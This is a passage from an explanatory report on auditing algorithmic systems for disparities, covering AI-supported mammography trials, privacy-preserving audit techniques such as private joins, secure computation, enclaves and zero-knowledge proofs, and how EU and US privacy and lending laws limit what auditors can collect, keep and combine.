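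But the extra variables could hide unfair treatment. Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. In a separate survey of mortgage borrowers, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of delays. If lenders give Black applicants less help, some of their applications will stay incomplete, and an auditor comparing the files will see a good reason for refusal. Bhutta and colleagues also acknowledge that past discrimination may have lowered applicants' credit scores, and they didn't test whether every lending rule was justified. Adding credit scores therefore made it much less likely that unequal treatment by lenders explained most of the gap, but it didn't establish that lending was fair.

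### Cancers that screening missed

When a radiologist misses a cancer on a mammogram, the screening record shows no cancer, but a clinic may diagnose it months later, before the woman's next screening. To count these *interval cancers*, overseers can link screening records to a cancer registry, as de Munck, Siesling and colleagues did for Dutch women diagnosed between 2006 and 2015.

Interval cancers were the main measure in MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. It randomly assigned them to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI, which marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work, gives results for the first 80,033 women: screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. These results couldn't show how many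 cancers each method had missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that to count those, the researchers had to wait until every woman had completed two years of follow-up.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts:

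| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than ordinary screening, defined as at most 20% more interval cancers. It narrowly met this standard, because the ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20. The 12% drop in interval cancers, which the press coverage emphasised, could easily be due to chance.

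The gain in sensitivity is better supported statistically (p = 0.031), but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. The AI group had 65 more cancers in total, although random assignment should have made the two groups similar. AI-supported screening may have found some of the extra cancers early, and others may be cancers that would never have caused symptoms. If early detection is the main reason, the AI group should have fewer cancers in later screening rounds.

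Random assignment also partly protects against matching errors. If a registry search misses one in ten interval cancers, it should miss the same share in both trial groups, so both rates will be too low but their ratio will be about right. Random assignment doesn't protect comparisons between ethnic groups, whose match rates may differ. MASAI couldn't make those comparisons because it didn't collect data on race or ethnicity.

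An overseer should also check software updates against linked records. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial AI system using data from Norway's screening programme. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. An overseer with only the screening records would have seen a clear improvement, but the new version was no better at detecting the cancers that radiologists had missed.

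A programme can also look for missed cancers straight away by giving some women with a clear mammogram a second test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial among women with clear mammograms whom AI had rated high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate in the comparison group. But scanning only high-risk women can't show how many cancers the AI misses among women it rates low-risk.

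A larger trial may settle whether AI reduces interval cancers. The NHS has begun recruiting for one called EDITH, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives its size as nearly 700,000 women over three years. If a trial of that size used MASAI's design and found the same ratio of 0.88, the confidence interval would be about 0.78 to 0.99, which would be evidence of a real reduction. The answer will take time because England invites women for screening only every three years.

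## Can an auditor get an answer without seeing the records?

After record linkage, someone normally has a file with each person's score, group and outcome. Several newer methods give an auditor the totals from such a file while keeping the records hidden.

Suppose a vendor's model flags patients at risk of a heart attack, and an auditor wants to know whether it misses more cases in group B than in group A. The vendor has the model and the list of patients it flagged. An insurer knows who had a heart attack, and a statistics office knows each patient's group. All three use the same ID numbers, so matching is easy. No party can work out these figures alone:

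| | Had a heart attack | Flagged | Missed | Share missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 160 | 128 | 32 | 20% |
| Group B | 40 | 24 | 16 | 40% |

Without any way to combine the records, the auditor would have to settle for bounds, as with the lender's two districts.

### A private join

In a *private join*, two organisations learn how many people are on both their lists, and the total of a number attached to each of those people, without showing each other the lists. Each organisation scrambles its IDs with a secret key and passes them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of the keys makes no difference, so a person on both lists ends up with the same code on each. One organisation also encrypts the attached numbers in a way that lets the other add them up without reading them.

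The insurer could list the 200 patients who had a heart attack, marking those the model missed with a 1 and the rest with a 0. The statistics office would list everyone in group B. The join would return the number of people on both lists, 40, and the sum of their marks, 16, so the model missed 40% of group B's cases. A second join would give 32 of 160 for group A, or 20%.

Both parties learn how many people appear on both lists, but only the insurer learns how many cases the model missed. The method joins only two lists and the example has three, so the vendor would first have to tell the insurer which patients it flagged.

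The parties also have to trust each other. Google's *Private Join and Compute*, the documentation for one version of the software, warns that the protocol is secure only if they follow the rules. For example, an insurer that wanted to know one patient's group could submit a list with that patient and 199 invented IDs. If the join found one person in common with the list for group B, the insurer would know that the patient was in that group.

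xD, a technology team at the US Census Bureau, has built a demonstration. Its *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025) describes a scenario in which the bureau supplies data on racial groups to another agency that has a model but doesn't record race. Walton and Lazovich (2024), in *Enabling Third-Party Audits of Algorithmic Systems with Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, say that joining the two sets of records this way is exact but takes a lot of computation and is open to privacy attacks. Much of the practical work had little to do with cryptography. For example, the team had to work around a government cloud service that didn't support the software's usual way of communicating (xD, *Privacy-preserving model auditing demo*, 2025). The demonstration shows that the software runs, but it used only public data, and the bureau has not yet used the software to find a disparity in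 a working system.

### Splitting every record into pieces

With *secure multi-party computation*, the vendor doesn't have to tell the insurer anything. Each party splits every number it holds into random pieces and sends one piece to each of, say, three servers run by separate organisations. The insurer might split the 1 that stands for a heart attack into 731, 502 and −1,232. The three pieces add up to 1, but none of them means anything alone. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a piece reveals nothing at all.)

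The servers can add hidden numbers by adding their pieces. They can also multiply hidden numbers, but this is slower because they have to exchange messages. For each patient, they multiply three hidden numbers: 1 if the patient had a heart attack, 1 if the patient is in group B, and 1 if the model didn't flag the patient. The product is 1 for a missed case in group B and 0 otherwise. The servers add up the products and combine their pieces of the total, which is 16. The same procedure gives the other counts. The auditor learns these totals, and nobody learns anything about a particular patient as long as the servers' operators don't pool their pieces.

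*PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) presents a software library for audits of this kind. The library can measure missed cases by group, and it gave the same answers as an ordinary calculation on unprotected data. These audits generally take longer if the servers also have to run the model on hidden data, or if the method has to protect against servers that cheat. The example should be fairly quick, because the vendor has already run the model and the servers only have to count.

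### A sealed part of a computer

An *enclave* is a part of a processor that other software on the same machine can't read. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that data are decrypted only inside the enclave. For the audit, the vendor, the insurer and the statistics office would agree on a short program that counts missed cases by group. The chip would then produce a signed statement, called an *attestation*, proving that it was running that program. The three institutions would check the attestation before sending in their encrypted records, and the program would release only the counts.

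The parties then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of each other. They also have to read the program carefully, because an attestation proves only which program is running, and a badly written program could still leak records.

The computing overhead is fairly small. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, put it at about 5–7% for ordinary use of a language model. Their company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave service. They also report tests by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, in which the overhead rose to 33–38% when the auditor recorded a large model's internal activity. Most of the increase came from the way the recording tool made the model run, which sent far more encrypted traffic between the main processor and the graphics chips. An auditor who only wants to count missed cases doesn't need access to the model's internal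 activity.

Several organisations have tried enclaves. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Privacy-Preserved Data Sharing for Evidence-Based Policy Decisions* describes a project that tested an enclave and secure computation on human services records. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports safety tests run in an enclave on the open model Llama-3.1. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2024 trial in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute evaluated a model in an enclave in under two hours. But the model was GPT-2, which is old and public, and the biology questions used to evaluate it were public too.

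In August 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, test its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model in this way. This time both sides had something to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google couldn't see the evaluators' unreleased prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google couldn't see the responses either. The enclaves were on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators depended more on the attestation than they would have with an independent host.

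Neither announcement gives the model's scores. The Gemini pilot also used test prompts, whereas an audit for missed heart attacks would need several custodians to load records about the same patients. An enclave can handle that, but the pilot is evidence only that a company and an evaluator can agree to use one.

### Questions the custodian has to approve

OpenMined's PySyft software, which ran the Gemini pilot, also allows a simpler arrangement without an enclave. A custodian loads its records onto its own server and gives the auditor invented data with the same structure. The auditor writes code, tests it on the invented data and submits it. If the custodian approves it, the code runs on the real records and the auditor gets the answer.

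With a remote query, the custodian sees the auditor's question, even though the auditor doesn't see the records. The custodian must also have all the relevant records, and nobody does in the heart attack example. Remote queries therefore help when a company has the evidence but won't release it, but they don't by themselves fix a vertical split.

OpenMined tested the arrangement in 2023 with the video site Dailymotion and with LinkedIn, as part of an international effort against extremist content online. Four outside researchers sent queries to the two companies. Beers and Toner report one finding, that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Few other trials of these methods have produced a result about a working system and its real users.

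In a case study for the UK government, OpenMined concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. That conclusion is premature, since the same case study advises against using PySyft on private data without OpenMined's help. The audited company can also veto questions. Dailymotion could have refused the one about suggestive videos, and a company with something to hide probably would refuse. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to answer important questions. They also list protection against deleted logs and swapped models as future work.

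Public bodies have also tried PySyft. OpenMined's *Bridging Borders, Protecting Privacy* describes a pilot with the UN and the statistics offices of the US, Canada and Italy. Slides from a USENIX (2024) talk describe the next phase as "synthetic data based on private data", which suggests the pilot had not yet used private records. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's centre for AI testing has since begun working with OpenMined on private evaluation methods.

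### What repeated questions reveal

Totals can still reveal information about individuals if someone asks for enough of them. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) considers a bank whose model developers aren't allowed to see applicants' race. A compliance team that can see it tells the developers the racial gap in approval rates for any model they submit.

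Suppose the test data cover 90 white and 10 Black applicants, and a developer submits a model that approves only one person. If that person is white, the white approval rate is 1 in 90, and the gap in approval rates is 1.1 percentage points in favour of white applicants. If the person is Black, the gap is 10 points in favour of Black applicants, so a single query that returns the gap reveals the person's race.

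The compliance team would probably notice such an odd model, but the developer can do the same with two ordinary models that differ in a single decision. Hamman and colleagues also showed that a developer doesn't need a query for each person. They made 40 versions of a model that predicted income, slightly altering its predictions each time, and asked for the gap in each version. The versions were about 86% accurate on average, so none would have looked suspicious. From the 40 answers, the researchers worked out the race of all 100 people in the test data. Forty queries were enough because one group was much smaller than the other.

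The usual defence is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to each answer. The parameter epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Changing one person's record can change the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most e^ε, which is 1.65 when ε is 0.5 and 1.11 when ε is 0.1. For a count, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε:

| ε | Standard deviation of the count | As a share of a group of 40 | As a share of a group of 4,000 |
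| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.8 people | 7 points | 0.07 points |
| 0.1 | 14 people | 35 points | 0.35 points |
| 0.05 | 28 people | 71 points | 0.71 points |

The noise is the same size for large and small groups, so it distorts the results for small groups most. In the example, the model missed 16 of the 40 cases in group B, and the gap between the groups is 20 percentage points. At an ε of 0.5, an auditor would usually still see that the model did worse for B, but at 0.1 the noise would often be larger than the gap. This assumes that the auditor knows the exact group sizes. If those must also stay private, they need noise too.

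Each answer weakens the privacy protection, so custodians set a total, the *privacy budget*, and divide it among the queries. More queries therefore make each answer less precise. If ten queries share a budget of 0.5 equally, each gets 0.05, and a count for B would have a standard deviation of 28 people in a group of 40. In the pilots with LinkedIn and Dailymotion, the companies set the budget, which determined how precise the audit could be.

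An auditor can make up for noise with more data. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* calculates that a private audit of a social media platform needs about four times as many samples as a non-private one for one measure of fairness, and at most 6.34 times as many. A platform with millions of users can supply the extra samples, but a hospital with data on heart attacks is limited to the cases it has seen.

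Adjusting the noise to the particular dataset might also help. Hamman and colleagues report that their method for this gave an average error of 1.2 points for 40 queries about 100 people at an ε of 10, compared with 24 points for standard noise. But the paper's formulas imply typical noise of more than 100 points for both methods in that case, so the reported errors look far too small.

People's devices can also add the noise before sending the data, an approach Apple has used to check for bias. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* approves of Apple letting users opt in and keeping the data for only 90 days. But both choices can limit an audit, because people who opt in may differ from those who don't, and 90 days would be too short to check a model that predicts heart attacks over a year.

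### A synthetic dataset from the company

A company can also answer many questions at once by releasing artificial records that resemble its real ones. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, propose a procedure with six steps:

1. The auditor tells the company how many records it wants and which protected attribute it is interested in.
2. The company runs its model on its own data and adds the predictions to the records.
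3. It either chooses a method of randomly altering the entries or trains a second model to generate artificial records.
4. It uses one of these to produce the number of records requested.
5. It sends them to the auditor.
6. The auditor calculates the disparity.

The auditor never queries the model, and the company learns little about what the auditor is looking for. The artificial records keep the relationships between group, outcome and prediction, so the auditor can measure a gap between groups in missed cases. But the vendor in the example couldn't produce these records, because it has no data on outcomes or groups.

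Garcia Bourrée and colleagues argue that auditing a model without the records, by submitting made-up applicants, is unreliable. They trained a model to predict income in California, where its true gap between men and women was 1 point. An auditor who tested it on people from another state would have misestimated that gap by about 13 points on average.

With ε set at 10, the artificial records gave much better estimates than made-up applicants did. This comparison overstates the artificial records' advantage, because the made-up applicants' characteristics were drawn at random, with every value equally likely. A competent auditor would at least use census data to choose those characteristics.

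The more serious problem is that an ε of 10 gives very little privacy. One version of P2NIA changes each entry at random with a known probability, so the auditor can correct for the changes on average. By the paper's formula, a yes-or-no entry stays the same 99.995% of the time when ε is 10, so the company would be releasing its records almost unchanged. At an ε of 1, the entry stays the same 73% of the time, which gives people real protection. But the estimates get worse as ε falls, and on one of the two datasets, the estimates from artificial records also became erratic at intermediate values of ε.

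P2NIA also requires the auditor to trust the company completely. A company that wanted to pass could generate records in which both groups did equally well.

### Proving a claim about a hidden model

A *zero-knowledge proof* addresses some of this mistrust by letting a company prove a statement about something hidden without revealing anything else. The vendor first publishes a *commitment* to its model, a code that doesn't reveal the model but lets others detect whether the vendor later swaps in a different one. The vendor then runs the model on test records and proves that the shares of missed cases in the two groups differ by, say, no more than 5 points. The auditor learns only whether the proof is valid. Because the true gap is 20 points, the vendor couldn't produce a valid proof on the real records.

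Most such schemes protect the model more than the patients, because the vendor needs to see the test records. The insurer and the statistics office would still have to combine their data first. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) hides both the training data and the model's weights, but reveals the model's architecture.

A valid proof can also mislead. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company that knows the test data in advance can get a certificate of over 99% accuracy for a model that is less than 30% accurate on fresh data.

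*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework designed to prevent several kinds of cheating. A vendor might show the auditor a fair model and a fabricated result, so the framework combines a commitment to the model with a proof that this same model passed. A vendor might also tune its model to the test or arrange for easy test cases, so the framework generates the test data openly using *coin tossing*, in which the parties jointly produce random numbers that none of them can control. The whole audit takes place before the model goes into use and needs no data from real users.

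For a model of 100 small decision trees and 10,000 test records with 10 variables each, the vendor took 42 seconds to produce the proof and the auditor took 2 seconds to check it. That is fast enough for many credit or medical scoring models, but large language models are much larger.

A vendor could still secretly replace the model once it is in use. To rule this out, the vendor would have to prove that each score came from the committed model. The vendor could also falsify its records of how people used the model. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) deals with this by having users give the auditor commitments to their own queries, so that the vendor can't alter the queries before the audit.

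*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) points out that these schemes need the provider's active cooperation and can take a lot of computing. Its own approach uses private information retrieval, which lets someone look up a database entry without the owner learning which one. This approach adds very little overhead.

### Correct sums on incomplete records

The main objection to all these methods is that they prove a calculation was correct for the data supplied, and the data may be false or incomplete. Suppose 10 of the 16 patients in group B whom the model missed had their heart attacks abroad, and the insurer never received a bill. The insurer's list then has 30 heart attacks in group B, of which the model missed 6, or 20%, the same share as in group A. A private join, secure computation and an enclave would all return this figure, and the vendor could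 get a valid zero-knowledge proof that its model had no gap between the groups.

The objection is right about missing records, but the risk of deliberate falsification depends on who supplies the data. In P2NIA, one company supplies everything and has a reason to make the result look good. In the example, the outcomes come from an insurer and the groups from a statistics office, and neither gains if the vendor passes. The vendor could still lie about which patients it flagged, unless the hospital kept its own copy of the flags or the vendor committed to them before the outcomes were known. Separate custodians can make an audit harder to rig if they don't collude.

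Hiding the records makes honest mistakes harder to find. In the brain tumour challenge, an organiser had to look at the expert outlines to find major errors in a tenth of them. An auditor who receives only two percentages can't notice that a hospital sent no data for August, or that a clerk entered the same birth date for hundreds of patients.

The auditor can recover some of this by asking for more totals from the same calculation, such as heart attacks per month, blank entries, and the share of each group that matched. If national statistics suggest that group B should have had about 40 heart attacks and the total is 30, the auditor has reason to investigate before accepting the result. Under differential privacy, each of these checks uses part of the privacy budget, so the auditor has to plan them before asking about the gap.

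## What do privacy laws let an auditor collect, keep and combine?

An audit needs legal permission even if cryptography hides the records. In the heart attack example, the insurer, the vendor and the statistics office each need a legal right to use their records for an audit before they can count missed cases together. Different rules apply to collecting, keeping and combining data, and a custodian may refuse even where the law allows all three.

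### Collecting sensitive data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), has applied since 25 May 2018. Anyone who processes personal data needs one of the legal grounds it lists, such as consent, a legal duty or a task in the public interest. Article 9 also bans processing *special categories* of data unless an exception applies. The special categories are data about a person's health, sex life, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, and union membership, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone.

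The list doesn't match the protected attributes in discrimination law. Sex and age aren't on it, so a lender can compare approval rates for men and women on an ordinary legal ground. It needs an exception to compare ethnic groups. Explicit consent is one exception, but people who consent may differ from those who don't. Another covers processing for a substantial public interest, but only if EU or national law provides for it.

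The original 2024 version of the EU's AI Act let *providers*, the companies that develop AI systems, process special categories of data to detect and correct bias, but only in high-risk systems, such as those that score borrowers or decide on benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with a new Article 4a on 27 July 2026. The new article also covers *deployers*, the institutions that use AI systems, and extends to systems and models that aren't high-risk. The Commission wanted to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the legislators refused, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

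Companies can use the allowance now, although the Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. It comes with these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough to find and correct the bias.
- The company limits re-use, secures the data and controls who can see them.
- No other party receives the special-category data or gets access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
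- The company records why it needed the data.

For deployers, and for providers of systems that aren't high-risk, the article expressly creates no duty to look for bias.

The third condition matters most to an outside overseer, because it means Article 4a mainly helps companies audit themselves. Suppose a bank collects applicants' ethnic origin under Article 4a and finds a 20-point gap in approvals. It can publish the gap, but it can't rely on the article to give the applicants' records to a university that wants to check the figure. (The article doesn't make clear whether an auditor working for the bank under contract counts as another party.) The bank could instead run the university's code on its own server and send back counts for large groups, as with the remote queries in the previous section.

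The Omnibus lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain the documentation that companies keep under the AI Act. They go through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems, which must request the documents from the company if necessary. But they can't get ethnic data this way if the company never collected it.

### Collecting race in US lending

Regulation B, the US rule on credit discrimination, bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions (CFPB, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). The ban on asking about race dates from March 1977, but lenders have to ask about it for most home loans, and some will have to for small-business loans.

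Any lender may also ask about race for a *self-test*, a voluntary study of whether it complies with the law, if it tells applicants that they don't have to answer. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* makes the results privileged if the lender corrects any likely violation. Regulators can't obtain privileged results when they examine the lender under the federal credit discrimination law, and applicants can't obtain them for a lawsuit under it. The lender can share the results with a consultant and keep the privilege. It loses the privilege if it voluntarily shows any part of them to a regulator or the public, so it can't publish only the favorable results and keep the rest privileged.

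The self-test privilege encourages lenders to test themselves, because a bad result usually won't become evidence against them. But it may also keep some of the best data on race from outside overseers. Regulators can still ask whether a lender ran a self-test, how it ran the test and what period the test covered. The privilege doesn't cover analysis of existing loan files, so it doesn't protect a lender that guesses race from the surnames and addresses in its files. This may discourage some lenders from doing such an analysis.

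Federal regulators also have less use for such data since the CFPB's rule dropping disparate impact took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the rule in May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog. They didn't ask the court to suspend it while the case continues, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Disparate-impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws (Mondaq, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, 2026). The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, the type of loan with the best records of race.

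Lenders will have to report less about small-business loans than planned. According to a summary in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued in May 2026 removed prices and reasons for refusal from the required data. Lenders must comply by 1 January 2028. An auditor will then be able to compare refusal rates between racial groups, but not the interest rates they paid. The rule also removed the finer categories of race and ethnicity, so an auditor could miss unfair treatment of a small group within a larger one.

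### What happens when auditors get less data

Under the GDPR's principle of *data minimisation*, personal data must be adequate for their purpose but limited to what is necessary. A cautious custodian may therefore send an auditor data on fewer people or fewer variables, or send artificial records. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits to measure how much this matters.

Researchers trained one model to predict which of 25,835 people on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years. Another predicted which of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. In each case they set aside 30% of the people for the audit and measured the model's racial gap. The real gaps were fairly small, so they also created versions with a large gap by reassigning people's race.

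The auditor had one of three levels of access: only the counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each group, individual records with the model's predictions, or individual records without them. At the third level, the auditor had to train a copy of the model. Zaccour and colleagues then reduced the quality of the data and checked how often the estimated gap stayed within the 95% confidence interval from the full audit data:

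| What the auditor received | Estimates inside the interval |
| --- | --- |
| 30% of the people | 68% |
| All the people, but with 1% of the disadvantaged group's values missing from the five most important variables | 72% with access to the model's predictions, 25% without |
| Synthetic records from three different generators | 8% or less |

The first figure looks worse than it is, because smaller samples always give more scattered estimates and these were still centred on the right value. With a reasonable number of people, the auditor usually reached the right conclusion. Mistakes were more likely when the sample and the true gap were both small. When the true gap in the parole model was 7 points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people made the wrong group look disadvantaged. With samples of 500 people, 25% did.

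Removing variables caused a different error. If the auditor had to run the model on the stripped records, estimates became unreliable once the two or three least important variables were removed from the insurance data, or the five to seven least important from the parole data. When the true gap was large, missing variables made it look smaller, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. The custodian can avoid the problem by running the model on the full records first and sending the auditor the predictions along with the remaining variables.

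Synthetic records also hid disparities. In records from one generator, PrivBayes, the groups appeared to fare equally whether the true gap was small or large, so an auditor using them would have cleared a model with a serious bias. P2NIA's artificial records did better in their own tests, but mainly at a setting that gave people very little privacy. These results should help a company that wants to use Article 4a, since it has to show that synthetic data wouldn't be enough.

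The counts by group worked well in the simulations, even with random noise added for privacy, unless the samples were small or the noise was heavy. A custodian could reasonably ask why an auditor also needs individual records. Zaccour and colleagues answer that these records let auditors investigate why a gap exists, which counts can't do. Their simulations were also easier than many real audits, because every file included race and the true outcome, and the auditor compared only two groups.

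### Keeping records long enough

The GDPR lets custodians keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, but it sets no specific time limit. Custodians can keep the data longer for research, statistics or public archives if they protect it properly.

US lenders have to keep credit records for a minimum period, whereas European lenders can break the rules by keeping them too long. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a US lender has to keep a consumer's application, and any recorded information it used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. The period is 12 months for most business credit. It can be as short as 60 days if the business has revenue of more than $1 million and doesn't ask for the records or the reasons for a refusal. A lender that knows it is under investigation has to keep the records until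 the case ends.

Twenty-five months may still be too short for loans that go bad in the third year or later. The rule also doesn't expressly require lenders to keep the model that made the decision, so an auditor might have the applicant's details but no way to run them through the model again.

The AI Act also sets minimum periods for keeping records on high-risk systems. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, but providers and deployers must keep its automatic logs for only six months unless other rules or the system's purpose require longer. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If a hospital deleted its logs after six months and kept no other copy of the scores, an auditor couldn't check a tool that predicts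 whether patients will have a heart attack within a year.

Deletion under Article 4a creates a similar problem. Suppose a bank finds a gap between ethnic groups, changes its model and deletes its records of applicants' ethnic origin. An auditor who arrives a year later can't check the finding, and the bank would have to collect the data again to show that the change worked. The bank can at least keep the counts for each group. An overseer who plans to return should ask for those counts, and for the code that produced them, before the bank deletes the records.

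The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order a company to retain data and documents. This power covers only systems the AI Office supervises itself, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms and search engines. An order can't recover what the company has already deleted. Custodians can also lose evidence through limits they chose themselves, as when the FAMOS trial lost two of its results because of a 30-day limit on raw data.

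### Combining records from different custodians

The GDPR's *purpose limitation* restricts what custodians may do with data they already have. An insurer that collects hospital bills to pay them can't use them to test a vendor's model if that is incompatible with the original purpose. The wording reproduced by the Carter Center makes an exception for scientific research and statistics, with safeguards. A university study of an AI tool would probably qualify. An investigation that might end in a fine is harder to describe as research, so a regulator would normally rely on a law that entitles it to the records.

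Some EU data and privacy rules may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments, which were still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Three laws open more specific routes:

| Law | Who can use it | What they can get | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US) | Public agencies that oversee health care, and their contractors | Identifiable records from hospitals and insurers | April 2003 |
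| European Health Data Space | Applicants with a permit for an approved purpose | Health records from several custodians, in a secure computing environment | 26 March 2029 for most data; 2031 for some, including genetic data |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Researchers approved by a national regulator | Internal data from very large platforms and search engines | 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect |

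HIPAA is the main US law on the privacy of health records. It lets hospitals and insurers give patients' records to a *health oversight agency* without the patients' consent, for audits and other oversight authorised by law. A state agency with that authority could collect Duke's readmission scores and the insurers' claims, then match the two. But HIPAA only permits the disclosure, so if a hospital refuses, the agency needs another law to compel it.

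Duke isn't an oversight agency, but another part of HIPAA lets an insurer share a patient's records with a hospital to assess the quality of care, if both have had a relationship with that patient. So HIPAA alone probably wouldn't have stopped Duke from getting claims to check its readmission score internally. A study meant mainly to produce general knowledge would have to follow the rules for research instead.

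The European Health Data Space could do more for vertical splits. Its approved purposes include testing and evaluating the algorithms in medical devices and AI systems, and it covers insurance claims as well as hospital records, but not lending. Custodians will have to supply the data once a national body grants a permit. Auditors will analyze the data in a secure environment and may take out only results that don't identify anyone. People can opt out, though, and if those who do are sicker or belong mostly to one group, the results will be misleading.

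The Digital Services Act is also limited to one sector. Researchers get access only to study *systemic risks* in the EU, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. According to Zaccour and colleagues, platforms can't refuse access for purely commercial reasons, and they should remove or disguise users' identities unless that would make the research impossible. Zaccour and colleagues suggest the Act as a model for other sectors, including public services. But it gives researchers only one side of a vertical split, because platforms rarely have records of what happened to their users afterwards.

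### When the law allows it and the custodian refuses

Custodians often cite privacy when they refuse to share data, and sometimes they are right. For example, a European bank can't give an auditor the ethnic data it collected under Article 4a. But many refusals have other causes. Kolpakov's *AI transparency without exposure* lists privacy law and limits on sending data across borders, but also the reputational risk of sharing sensitive information, which is not a legal barrier.

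Zaccour and colleagues argue that data protection law doesn't generally stop researchers from getting data, because the GDPR requires data to be adequate as well as limited. They describe companies that refuse access, citing intellectual property or fearing that people will game the system. Governments also withhold information. The UK dropped a biased visa algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge, but never released further information about how it worked. When journalists at Lighthouse Reports asked for outcome data on a welfare algorithm, the custodian refused on privacy grounds, so the journalists could compare how often the algorithm flagged each group, but not how often it was wrong.

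A hospital may refuse to send records to an auditor even when the law allows it. It has to pay staff to prepare the records and may be liable if someone steals them, and it gains little if the audit shows that the tool works.

When an institution cites privacy law to refuse a disclosure, an auditor can ask which provision forbids it and whether that provision also forbids releasing counts. If the institution can't name a provision, the obstacle is probably secrecy or cost, which a legal duty to cooperate might remove but a better encryption method may not.

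### Should the records go into one file?

The usual argument for pooling records is that it exposes harm to small groups. Suppose a tool misses 8 of 20 heart attacks in a small ethnic group at one hospital. That could easily be bad luck. If 30 hospitals have similar numbers, the tool has missed 240 of 600, which is hard to attribute to luck. Zaccour and colleagues estimate that auditors need at least several hundred people in each group, even when the data are good.

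This example doesn't require a pooled file, because the hospitals could send their counts to be added up. Pooling helps more when nobody knew in advance which group to count. If the tool does badly only for disabled women in that ethnic group, a pooled file lets an auditor find this after the audit has started. It also lets the auditor link records and check them for errors.

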